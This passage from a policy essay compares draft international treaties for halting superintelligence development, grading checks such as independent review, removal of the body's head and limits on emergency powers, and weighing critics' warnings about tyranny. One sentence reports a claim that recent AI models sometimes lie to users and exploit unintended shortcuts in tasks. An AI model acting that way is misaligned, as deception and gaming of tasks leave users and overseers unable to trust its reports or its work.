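The laboratory cannot object to the order, but its government can raise a concern under Article XI and ask the council for help. The council does not have to suspend the order while it considers the concern.

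The United States or China can veto the order, but it is unclear how soon. Article III.3.c gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and mentions no waiting period, which suggests that either country could cancel the cut on the first day. However, the clause on emergency changes says they "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only after that period. An immediate veto seems more likely, because Scher and colleagues write in the commentary that the technical body's rapid decisions must survive a veto by any council member, but the text is ambiguous.

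After thirty days, the cut lapses unless both council members approve it, but the draft does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same order the next day. If either member can veto an order immediately, repeated renewals would last only as long as both tolerated them. They might well do so when the order hurts only a third country, because neither would have to vote for it openly. The problem is worse if each order is guaranteed to stand for thirty days, because the Director-General could then keep the cut in force against one member's wishes for as long as the other refused to agree to a dismissal.

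The ordinary procedure might suit an overreaching Director-General even better than the emergency one. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, but under Article XIV it may make them itself, subject to veto. If Article XIV governs, a routine change would stand until a council member objected, whereas an emergency change expires unless both members approve. The Director-General would choose which procedure to use, and so could avoid the stronger safeguard on emergency changes.

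### A misused Protective Action

In a second hypothetical case, one of the two council members disables a data centre in Brazil with a cyberattack, citing secret intelligence about an illegal training run. Brazil, a member of the agreement, replies that the site was only running permitted models for a company that competes with the attacker's firms.

Article XII limits such an attack. It must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and outside emergencies the attacking state must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state may not use the attack as a pretext for seizing territory or resources or for changing a regime. It must minimise harm to civilians where practical, though "subject to mission requirements". It must also publish a statement that explains the purpose, identifies the targets and sets out when the action will end. Scher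 and colleagues argue that similar treaties leave the use of force implicit, and that one advantage of addressing it openly is that the text can include measures against misuse.

These limits all depend on enforcement. The attacker can delay its public statement until it decides that "security permits" one. Brazil can complain under Article XI, which expressly covers misuse of Protective Actions. The attacker must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If Brazil is not satisfied, it can turn to the council, which must review every Protective Action anyway (XII.9).

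The attacker holds one of the council's two seats. If a finding of misuse counts as a "proactive" decision, it requires consensus, so the attacker can block it. The draft never defines "proactive", so a finding might instead count as a reaction to events and fall outside the consensus rule. That would hardly help Brazil, because the draft provides no other voting rule, and even a simple majority of two members requires both votes. Only a rule excluding the accused state from the vote would change the result, and the draft has no such rule.

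Even a favourable finding might not help Brazil much. The remedies in XI.3 are additional monitoring, restrictions on AI activities, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions and a recommendation of Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues designed these for states that pursue dangerous AI, and they do not include compensation for a wrecked data centre. Meanwhile, Brazil has promised not to retaliate against "measured" actions, and nobody has ruled on whether this one was measured.

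A country outside the agreement would be even worse off, since it could not use Article XI. The council would have to review the attack, but the attacked country would have no right to take part in the review. That country could go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes.

The other council member is the most likely source of restraint. Neither China nor the United States would quietly accept an attack by the other on one of its partners, and both have intelligence services that could check the attacker's claims. But this restraint comes from the balance of power, which exists without any agreement, and it fails if the two powers both approve of the attack or trade favours over it.

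### Can one council member protect the Director-General?

The draft fails the check on removal. It allows the council to recall the Director-General but sets no separate voting rule for doing so. Recall looks like a proactive decision, since it changes the status quo. If so, it requires consensus, and one friendly council member can keep the Director-General in office.

Bustani's dismissal shows an advantage of requiring consensus, since the United States could not have forced out a Director-General of this body without China's agreement. If recall instead counted as a form of oversight, like the veto, either country alone might be able to dismiss the Director-General, and the body would be even more exposed to pressure than the OPCW was. Under either reading, the draft does not require stated grounds or a hearing.

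Even if one council member protected the Director-General, the other could veto the technical body's decisions one by one and refuse to renew the appointment when the first term ended. A veto could not undo a leak or make the Director-General investigate a complaint he would rather ignore. Rather than wait up to four years for the term to end, a council member that had lost confidence in the Director-General might withhold its contribution to the budget, which only two states fund.

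### What changed after September 2025

The draft's predecessor, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its writers say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The treaty's governing body, the International Superintelligence Agency, looks more like the OPCW. A conference of all member states, with one vote each, determines policy, adopts the budget and elects ten members of a fifteen-seat council. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

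Under this structure, the attacker in the Brazilian case would have had one vote out of fifteen, so a majority could have found against it, and the council would have had to report its review to the full conference. The head would also have been easier to remove, because recall took a two-thirds vote and no single state could block it. The September version therefore gets a "yes" for removal. Its other marks are the same as the November draft's, because it too lacks a court, an outside audit and a right of complaint for people and firms.

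Other member states also had more control over amendments to the treaty. Any state could propose one, a third of the members had to support considering it, and a single rejection defeated it. The November draft limited that power to two member states.

Laboratories lost some protection too. Under the September draft, a proposed training run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within thirty days. The agency could extend the deadline, but governments could appeal against excessive delays. It also had to keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. The November draft removed the deadline and the appeal, gave the American and Chinese inspectors their power to refuse, and gave the technical body its duty to share everything with both countries. It also added the remote switch for disabling chips.

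The September version had weaker checks on emergency powers. The Director-General had the same thirty-day power, and the council needed only a majority of members present and voting to extend a change if a day of seeking consensus failed. The quorum was ten, so the five permanent members and one elected state could have extended an emergency change, and even fewer votes would have been enough if some members abstained. Neither the United States nor China had a veto, so the council could have overruled both. Requiring joint approval from the two countries makes a long emergency less likely, but it leaves the decision to a much smaller group.

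The November draft also narrowed some of the powers over research. The September draft restricted any research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, as well as any research that made frontier models more efficient to develop or use. The November draft restricts such research only if it materially advances progress towards superintelligence or threatens verification, and it expressly permits work on specific applications. It also dropped a provision for monitoring researchers' whereabouts and gave the home state the right to oversee interviews.

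Scher and colleagues attribute the new structure mainly to the positions of the United States and China. No agreement would work without both countries, and each would insist on checking the other with its own intelligence services. The November draft therefore centralises only what it must, to preserve as much state autonomy as possible, and requires only a few countries to agree to a change so that the rules can adapt quickly. They add in the commentary that an international body with intelligence capabilities strong enough to replace national ones would be unprecedented.

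These are good reasons to give the two powers a veto and their own inspectors. They don't explain why the council should stop reporting to other members on its reviews of Protective Actions, or why laboratories should no longer have a deadline for decisions on their training runs. Scher and colleagues leave room for other states to join the council, but under the consensus rule each new member could also block a finding against itself.

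Later publications have not changed the checks. Scher and colleagues presented a version of the paper at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's 2026 conference. It describes the same structure and refers readers to the full paper for the agreement's text. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI restates the consensus rule, the vetoes and the thirty-day limit, and suggests that the council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of only the United States and China. It also describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" of disputes, though in the Brazilian case a council of those two members would include the state that carried out the attack.

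## Do the other published drafts do better?

The other published drafts generally do no better. A 2023 draft treaty for a global cap on computing power contains fewer checks than either version of MIRI's, and most of the shorter proposals name only one or two. But several would give the governing body less power, so a missing court or audit would matter less.

A gap means more in a full treaty text than in a short proposal, which leaves out most things. Someone who writes a treaty article by article has to decide who settles disputes, so a dispute clause that leaves out private companies reflects either a choice or an oversight. Only the full treaty texts therefore get a "yes", "in part" or "no" in the comparison below. The shorter proposals get credit for any check they name and no penalty for the rest. OpenAI's 2023 call for something like an IAEA for superintelligence is too general to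 get credit for any check.

### The compute-cap treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a fourteen-article draft "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". States would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling as in the MIRI draft, and regulate developers above 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's lower threshold. Sixteen H100 chips would reach 10²¹ FLOP in about 17 hours at the speed assumed earlier. The treaty would enter into force sixty days after a second country ratified it.

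Article VI of Miotti's treaty commits states only to negotiate in good faith to create a governing agency, and it sets no deadline. One of Miotti's models, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, could rely on the IAEA, which was already more than a decade old. If Anyone Builds It's *Article III* explains that MIRI's September 2025 draft commits its members to creating such a body because AI has none. Until the agency in Miotti's treaty existed, the treaty's main international body would be a yearly conference of member states in Geneva.

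Article VI does specify the agency's role. It would verify compliance, do its own research on highly powerful AI and adjust both thresholds. It could also lift the ban if it acquired "compelling evidence that they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence. "They" seems to mean the agency, which would then be judging its own readiness. After ten years of research it would have an obvious motive to decide that it was ready, and no other organ would have to agree.

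The power over thresholds also reaches further in Miotti's text than in the MIRI draft, because Article II bans possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them. DeepSeek-V3 and about thirty larger models already exceed it. Any cut in the ceiling could outlaw models that companies had trained legally and that their customers used every day. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, describe their agreement as preserving access to current, safe AI applications.

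Under Miotti's treaty, the South Korean laboratory with a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would answer to its own government and would not need approval from American or Chinese inspectors. The government would have to make developers in that range follow safeguards. If the agency cut the ceiling to 10²³ FLOP, South Korea would have to stop the run. The laboratory could perhaps sue its government at home, but it would have no way to challenge the agency.

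South Korea could not easily challenge the agency either. Article XII covers disputes between states, and the agency is not a state. Even between states, it requires only negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose under Article 33 of the UN Charter, so both sides would have to agree to arbitration or judicial settlement. The Geneva conference might help, since it reviews the thresholds every year (Articles III and X). But Article VI makes the agency "responsible for adjusting" them, and the treaty has no rule on whose decision prevails if they disagree or what majority the conference needs.

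The treaty's definition of FLOP also covers only single-precision (32-bit) operations, while developers now do much of the training of large models in lower-precision formats. Somebody would have to decide how to count those operations, and the treaty does not specify who. That person or body could put a laboratory over the limit by setting a strict conversion rate, without formally changing the threshold.

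South Korea would, however, have two practical defences that it lacks under the MIRI draft. First, the treaty gives the agency no means of forcing South Korea to comply. Article VI makes effective enforcement the agency's main purpose, but the text leaves the means to later negotiation and contains no remote switches or Protective Actions. The treaty itself only obliges states to take enforcement measures and to report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. Second, South Korea could withdraw on six months' notice, with a statement of the extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests, and would not have to surrender any chips. Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It* is much stricter, requiring twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must help the agency certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI.

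Under Miotti's rules, members could therefore leave an agency that abused its powers. But a country that wanted to race ahead could leave just as easily and start a banned training run six months later.

The treaty protects whistleblowers slightly better than it first appears to. Article I defines a whistleblower as anyone who reports "unlawful or dangerous" AI development practices to the state where they take place or to a trusted international agency. Because the agency would work on powerful AI, an employee who reported a reckless experiment to the host country would seem to qualify. The treaty therefore gets an "in part" on the check for audit, publication and whistleblowing. But the definition would not cover an employee who found a colleague selling secrets, and Article VIII leaves protecting whistleblowers to states, so it does not bind the agency as an employer.

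The treaty requires states to report the size and location of their large concentrations of chips, and civilian developers to share evidence of dangerous capabilities. Its preamble supports privacy-preserving ways to monitor hardware, but none of its articles restricts who may see the reported information or how they may use it. Together, the chip reports would show where the world's most valuable computing sites are, which would interest spies and saboteurs.

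Article IV requires member states to prepare and rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run or withdrawing access to a dangerous model. It does not define an emergency or limit how long a halt may last. This matters less than it would in the MIRI draft, because the member states would hold the emergency powers and the agency would have none.

### Blueprints for a joint laboratory

A month before the compute-cap treaty, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a much more powerful body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train AI models above a compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs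 and would withhold advanced chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that audits of finished systems come too late, because a system may improve rapidly during training.

A monopoly on development would make abuse more dangerous. A regulator that misuses its powers can stop other people's work, but states that captured MAGIC could also keep its results for themselves, leaving them with the only advanced AI in the world.

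Hausenloy and colleagues offer some protection against this. They would open membership to all countries, share the benefits equitably and put the laboratory in a neutral place such as Singapore. But they concede that inclusion may conflict with security, and suggest that many countries join the ban while fewer take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up advanced AI without being able to see for themselves what the laboratory was doing with it.

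MAGIC would first build systems that were provably safe but no more capable than existing ones. It would then slowly make them more capable, and if it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. This is a real restriction on the body, but its strength depends largely on who judges the proof. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, leaves the decision to "world leaders and AI experts". It promises "democratic oversight" when it introduces the consortium, but does not say there who would vote or how.

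The proposal is strictest about secrecy. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. They could not join similar projects after leaving. The MIRI draft sets no penalty for staff who leak.

But the same rules would make misconduct very hard to expose. Suppose an engineer realises that her team's work is going to one member's air force. She knows only her own part of the project, she risks prison if she talks to a journalist, and she cannot take a similar job elsewhere. The UNSCOM affair became public because officials talked to the press, and MAGIC's rules would deter officials from doing that.

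Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, because centralised research might be slow and lack variety. A network would let researchers at one site test another site's claims, but it would be harder to keep secure. Their paper sets out a vision and deliberately leaves aside the detailed rules for enforcing a ban, so its gaps are weaker evidence of its priorities than gaps in a treaty would be.

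The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a 2023 blueprint by Tolga Bilge, would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and unconditionally ban those above 2.5 × 10²⁵, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The ban appears to apply to the laboratory as well, and outsiders can verify a limit on computing more easily than a claim that a model is provably safe.

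Like any fixed threshold, however, the ceiling would become less restrictive as algorithms improved, so somebody would have to keep lowering it. If the council that ran the laboratory had that job, it could loosen its own limit by doing nothing.

### Pausing development on evidence

Scholefield and colleagues propose a less centralised arrangement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would allow development above a compute threshold only under rigorous oversight. A network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI, would oversee audits of companies' models, information security and governance. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

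That condition limits the network's mandate. The MIRI draft bans training above the ceiling regardless of the evidence, whereas the network would first have to reach a finding about risk. Spreading the work across several national institutes could also stop any one official from acting alone.

The network's resistance to capture would depend on its voting rule. If any single institute could order a pause, American officials could stop a Chinese company's work, and Chinese officials could stop an American company's. If all the institutes had to agree, each could block a pause on its own country's companies. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, writes that the treaty would also need China to be effective.

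Any finding about risk would rest on evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues call these an immature science. Changing the wording of a test can significantly alter the result, and the UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The burden of proof therefore matters, and Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on it. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create biological weapons. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

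Righetti's approach is much better at preventing abuse, because a body that has to demonstrate danger must produce evidence that an independent panel can examine, whereas a body that may refuse until it feels satisfied can refuse indefinitely. But a test can only detect a danger that somebody has thought of, and Scholefield and colleagues consider it impossible to anticipate every way AI could cause harm. Anyone who believes the first superintelligence could kill everyone will want developers to carry the burden of proof, even though this gives officials more discretion.

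Thresholds involve a similar choice. PauseAI, a campaign group, would combine three criteria in its threshold: 10²⁵ FLOP, the number of parameters, and "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. A company can calculate the FLOP of a planned training run, but it cannot know what a regulator will expect the model to do. PauseAI accepts that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of its threshold may be hard to enforce. This part may also be easy to abuse, since an official who wanted to stop a particular company could forecast that its model would exceed GPT-4.

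Letting an agency adjust thresholds is not unusual. Scholefield and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, a 2023 executive order by President Biden and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, which all gave officials this task. But a company in Europe or the United States can ask a court to decide whether an agency has exceeded its powers. Miotti's treaty and both MIRI versions delegate this task too, without providing a court.

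The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also deliberately leaves out part of the problem. The Existential Risk Observatory says the treaty's scope is loss of control, and lists the "geopolitical risks of intent-aligned superintelligence" among the subjects it has not covered. These are the dangers of a superintelligence that obeys whoever controls it. The group considers some of the omitted risks hugely important and may address them in later work.

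### Tribunals

An independent tribunal that could overrule the governing body would be the clearest answer to the critics. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is ambitious enough that one might expect it to include one. In the first of its three phases, countries would prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years. National regulators could shut down training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. The second phase would create international institutions, including a joint research project, and the third would develop transformative AI under human control.

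The plan calls for national regulators with adequate independence from political decision-making. Such independence could protect a company from political pressure at home, but it would not restrain an international body and would be hard to achieve in a one-party state.

The summary of *A Narrow Path* calls for an international response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed with all the dangers that come from that", which acknowledges the danger of one country dictating terms to the rest. But the main risk it describes for the new institutions is collapse caused by rivalry between states or by rogue developers, both of which are outside threats. The summary does not settle whether the institutions would be subject to a tribunal, who could bring a case, or whether the judges could rule against the institutions.

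Without those details, even a tribunal would not refute the charge of neglect. It might hear only the governing body's cases against states, which would make it a means of enforcement, or only disputes between states, which would leave the South Korean laboratory dependent on its government, as Article XII of Miotti's treaty does. The ILO Administrative Tribunal could rule against the OPCW only because Bustani was one of its officials. A full answer would require a tribunal that hears complaints against the body from companies and individuals, with judges whom the council cannot dismiss. In the table, *A Narrow Path* therefore gets neither credit for a tribunal nor a mark against it.

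The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, does mention adjudication. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. The proposal outlines a protocol on AI risks under which states would coordinate the licensing of higher-risk AI, confine very high-risk AI to a joint laboratory, and prohibit extreme-risk AI until they had sufficient safety measures.

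The protocol could divide this work among a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency, a laboratory and "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes". This is the clearest separation of functions in any of the blueprints. It would keep the laboratory apart from the agency that monitors it, whereas Miotti's agency would do both jobs. But the protocol's agency would still both set standards and monitor whether others followed them. The phrase about disputes also leaves open who could bring a case.

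### Narrower mandates

Another way to prevent abuse is to give the governing body less to do. Bayer (2025) proposes a "minimalist but enforceable" International AI Governance Organisation with a narrow mandate that would not replace national regulation. Bayer considers the IAEA only a partly valid model for it because AI development is decentralised and moves fast.

A narrow mandate makes overreach easier to recognise, because officials have fewer purposes to cite. It does little to prevent capture, since two dominant states could use even a short list of powers for their own ends. Bayer's list of threats also includes strategic disinformation, and a body responsible for preventing it could end up judging political speech.

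ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (July 2026) starts from the fact that states are spending heavily on their own computing infrastructure, models and regulations. It would limit international coordination to the narrow points where those national systems conflict. It refers to the framework that banking regulators adopted in 2011 for banks whose failure could damage the world economy. International bodies identify those banks, but national authorities supervise them.

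A similar division of labour for AI would leave most decisions with national officials, so companies and researchers could still use whatever courts they have at home. But it would be much less useful for a worldwide halt, because a country that controlled its own laboratories and wanted to build superintelligence would face few obstacles beyond its own laws.

### Comparison of the drafts

The marks in the table's first three columns apply to complete treaty texts. The last column lists checks named in the shorter proposals, including TAISC's limit on its laboratory. A dash means there is nothing to credit, which is different from a "no".

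| Check | MIRI, September 2025 | MIRI, November 2025 | Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | Named in other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited mandate | In part | In part | In part: purpose and a condition for lifting the ban (VI) | TAISC: ceiling on the laboratory; MAGIC: stop if safety is unproven; Conditional AI Safety Treaty: pause only if risks are unacceptable; Bayer: narrow mandate |
| 2. Separation of functions | In part | In part | No: one agency verifies, researches and sets thresholds (VI) | *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*: separate council, commission, agency and laboratory |
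| 3. Independent review | No | No | No: disputes between states only (XII) | *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*: adjudication, parties unspecified |
| 4. Complaints by persons and firms | No | No | No (XII) | – |
| 5. Limits on emergency powers | In part | In part | No: no definition or time limit (IV) | – |
| 6. Workable removal of the head | Yes | No | No: agency not yet designed (VI) | – |
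| 7. Audit, publication and whistleblowing against the body | In part | In part | In part: reports of dangerous research (I, VIII) | – |
| 8. Limits on the use of information | In part | In part | No: reporting duties without limits on use (V, VIII) | MAGIC: prison for leaks |

The most common check is a limited mandate, but most of the bodies would decide for themselves whether they had reached the limit. Miotti's agency would decide when superintelligence was safe enough to build, and the network of safety institutes would decide which risks were unacceptable. TAISC's ceiling is firmer because it is a number, though somebody would have to keep revising it. Without independent review, a limited mandate depends heavily on the good faith of the people it is supposed to restrain.

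A right of complaint for individuals and firms is the rarest check, and none of the three treaty texts includes one. None of them creates an independent court either. Only the September version of MIRI's draft has a workable way to remove the head of the governing body. All three treaty texts protect people who report dangerous AI development, but none fully protects an employee who reports corruption inside that body.

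Most of the existing checks protect states. States can withdraw from all three treaties, and only states can use the dispute procedures. This is partly because the treaties draw on arms control agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments make with one another.

But the AI blueprints would affect individuals much more directly. Under the MIRI draft, foreign officials could interview researchers about their work, and MAGIC would monitor its scientists' private lives. Miotti's treaty would require private developers to report on their own models. A dispute procedure borrowed from arms control does not cover the people subject to these measures.

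The number of marks is a poor measure of how dangerous each body would be. The compute-cap treaty has the fewest checks of the three, but it gives its agency no way to coerce anyone, and a government could leave within six months. MIRI's September version has the most, but it treats outsiders harshly. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would let only members own chips and factories that, unsupervised, could contribute to superintelligence. A country that distrusted the agency would have to accept its authority or give up advanced chips.

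The drafts have not steadily improved either. MIRI's September 2025 draft had more checks than Miotti's treaty, but the November version dropped one of them. ICT4Peace's proposal would reduce the need for checks by giving international bodies less to do, but that is little help to anyone who wants a worldwide halt.

The similarities between the blueprints are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a few people who know each other's work account for most of these texts. Miotti helped write the MAGIC proposal, *Taking control*, the compute-cap treaty and *A Narrow Path*. Bilge wrote TAISC, contributed to *A Narrow Path* and advised Scholefield and colleagues. MIRI is behind both 2025 treaty drafts. A gap that recurs in these texts may therefore reflect shared models and priorities more than several independent decisions to omit a check.

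## What do the critics charge, and how do the drafts' authors answer?

The best-known critics of a worldwide halt object to any global power strong enough to enforce one. They wrote about enforcement in general in 2023, two years before MIRI's drafts appeared. Few critics seem to have read the blueprints clause by clause. The 2023 argument helps explain why missing checks would be dangerous, but it does not show which blueprints lack them.

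### Would a long halt need a police state?

Nora Belrose writes in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the mechanisms for enforcing a global pause would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". She says little to support this, because most of her essay assumes that a pause would not be international. For the full argument she refers readers to Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). (He is not the Peter Barnett who co-wrote the MIRI draft.)

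Matthew Barnett argues that a long pause in AI development would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. He compares the problem to tax havens, which persist because each one profits by undercutting the rest, even though governments broadly agree that they would all gain from a common minimum tax on capital. A country that developed AI while everyone else paused would gain much more than a tax haven does, and he thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

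He then argues that this government would have to watch almost everyone, because training AI keeps getting cheaper. He suggests that 10²⁴ FLOP could eventually be enough to train human-level AI, based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect after about three and a half halvings, or roughly a decade. Better algorithms would shorten that time. To stop people from developing them, the government would have to police what researchers tell one another, which most people regard as free speech.

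Matthew Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. To illustrate such a state, he quotes philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear and officials can monitor.

His figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is also the training limit in both the MIRI draft and the compute-cap treaty. If he is right, developers could one day train human-level AI within both limits, unless somebody kept lowering them.

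Scher and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They warn that if algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored will shrink by the same factor, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. According to MIRI's summary of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the draft's limit of sixteen H100s equals 48 to 160 home computers. At a threefold improvement each year, the limit would shrink to a single home computer in three and a half to five years. A December 2025 post on MIRI's technical governance blog suggests that the cost of matching an existing model might be falling much faster, perhaps sixtyfold a year. At that rate, the limit would shrink to a single home computer in about one year.

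This is why the draft bans research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues would monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can improve the algorithms, so that nobody has to monitor everyone's computer later. Matthew Barnett sees the policing of research as already part of the problem. Both sides accept the trend but disagree about whether a government can stop it by watching only specialists. The draft's methods might sustain a halt for five or ten years. Over several decades, a few leaked discoveries could make the sixteen-chip limit useless, and the governing body would then have a strong argument for wider surveillance.

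Jeffrey Heninger, in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, answers Belrose and Matthew Barnett that past bans have stopped technologies without producing a dystopia. Matthew Barnett's own essay contains good examples. Many countries have banned human cloning indefinitely, a treaty has prohibited nuclear tests above ground since 1963, and regulation has helped keep American nuclear power roughly flat since 1990. None of these measures required a police state. But a country that defied them could not expect to become richer than everyone else combined, and a nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than a better training method.

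Matthew Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that one was, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Scher and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from later models, which sometimes lie to users and exploit unintended shortcuts in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, which adding an appeals panel to a treaty would not resolve.

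### Who would end the halt?

A second argument is that powers can outlast their purpose. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Matthew Barnett expects a temporary AI pause to become permanent too. If the fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, no test can prove a new system safe, and a rule that requires proof may never let anyone resume. He also expects people with other reasons for opposing AI, such as fear for their jobs, to support the pause. Belrose predicts a culture war over when to lift a pause that has little to do with the state of safety research.

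The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions include a long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They add that world leaders may first want solutions to unemployment, power concentration and geopolitical instability.

That last addition strengthens the critics' case. No government has ever solved unemployment, and a council that had to mitigate it before ending the halt could justify its own existence for a very long time. The consensus rule would also let the United States or China block a relaxation alone. Either would have a reason to do so if it was behind when the halt began, or if it had grown comfortable with the control the halt gave it over other countries' chips.

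In their defence, Scher and colleagues seem more worried that the agreement will end too soon. They describe leaders who suspect a covert project and must choose between letting it continue and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. They also write that a short pause might be enough, and that they planned for decades only because nobody knows how hard the problem is. That uncertainty is a good reason to allow a long halt, but a weaker reason to leave the conditions for ending it out of the agreement, because a treaty can specify who decides and on what evidence without fixing a date.

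### What critics say about the blueprints themselves

The criticism closest to MIRI's proposals is a July 2025 blog post, *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia*. It calls an earlier paper by members of MIRI's team, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warns that chip tracking, centralised data centres and switches built into hardware would create openings for corruption and abuse.

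The post appeared four months before the November draft and criticises a paper about technical capabilities, such as switching off chips. A paper of that kind would not be expected to include an appeals procedure, so the post's objection is to the powers themselves. It leaves open whether a treaty could make them safe. The November draft includes some of those powers, among them the possibility of a remote switch, and its checks on them are mostly vetoes for two governments.

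*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog essay on how AI policy could go wrong, describes a trade-off. Concentration of power is a reason to spread AI widely and to demand transparency about how governments and laboratories use it, while other risks point towards tighter control. The essay rejects both extremes. It also says that a future controlled by AI or by a small group of unelected people would be bad even if everyone were materially well off.

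This worry applies to both sides of the debate over a halt. The head of an AI company is unelected, and so are the Director-General and the inspectors in the MIRI draft. Elected leaders would control only one of the two permanent votes on the draft's council, since China does not hold competitive national elections.

Dean Ball's *On Technological Destiny* argues more broadly that people want different things from the future and that attempts to impose one private vision of world order tend to go badly. Ball therefore favours the classical liberal idea of the state as an umpire. Superintelligence is a hard case for this idea because one group's judgment would be imposed on everybody both by a worldwide ban and by a company that built the technology against most people's wishes. At the least, the idea suggests that the governing body should have to follow published rules and that someone else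 should be able to correct it.

Readers who responded to MIRI's announcement of the November draft mostly asked whether governments would ever sign it and how long a halt needed to last. One objected to the withdrawal terms, asking why a superpower would create a body from which it could never take its power back. A member of the team admitted having little confidence in those terms. But that objection concerned the interests of superpowers, the parties the draft already protects best.

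### Three versions of the charge

Each of the three treaty texts contains at least two of the eight checks in part, so critics who write as if the blueprints had no checks are wrong.

A better version of the charge is that the checks protect powerful states but do little for weaker states, firms and individuals. This is true of all three texts for firms and individuals, since none lets a company or a researcher bring a complaint. For weaker states, it is true mainly of the November draft. In the September version, every member had a vote in the conference, and a country could leave Miotti's agency within six months without giving up its chips.

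Scher and colleagues answer that the structure reflects where power lies. They expect that other states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development" may join the council. South Korea might qualify because its companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, but Brazil probably would not. Membership depends on how much a country could help or hinder a halt, so the countries that most need protection are the least likely to get a seat.

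The authors also expect most other countries to join voluntarily once they understand the danger, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. MIRI argues in a follow-up post from November 2025 that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter projects in countries that refused to join.

This may well be right about enforcement, but the same control would give the coalition leverage in disputes unrelated to superintelligence. Suppose the United States and Brazil quarrel over steel tariffs. Brazil has ordered AI chips for its hospitals, and the technical body has approved the transfer. The United States could veto that approval without giving a reason and wait for Brazil to concede on tariffs. Brazil would gain nothing by leaving the agreement, because countries outside it may not own such chips in significant numbers.

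The third version of the charge is that the authors mention safeguards without designing them. This is unfair to the parts of the draft on cheating, which set exact deadlines and limits, but fair to the parts on abuse. When Scher and colleagues discuss whether their plan would enable authoritarianism, they use a single sentence to name multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency as measures that could reduce the risk. They do not say who would run these measures or what would happen if an official ignored them.

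The same criticism applies to *Taking control* and the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, but both are outlines, while the MIRI draft is a full text with commentary on each article.

### Would the present course concentrate power more?

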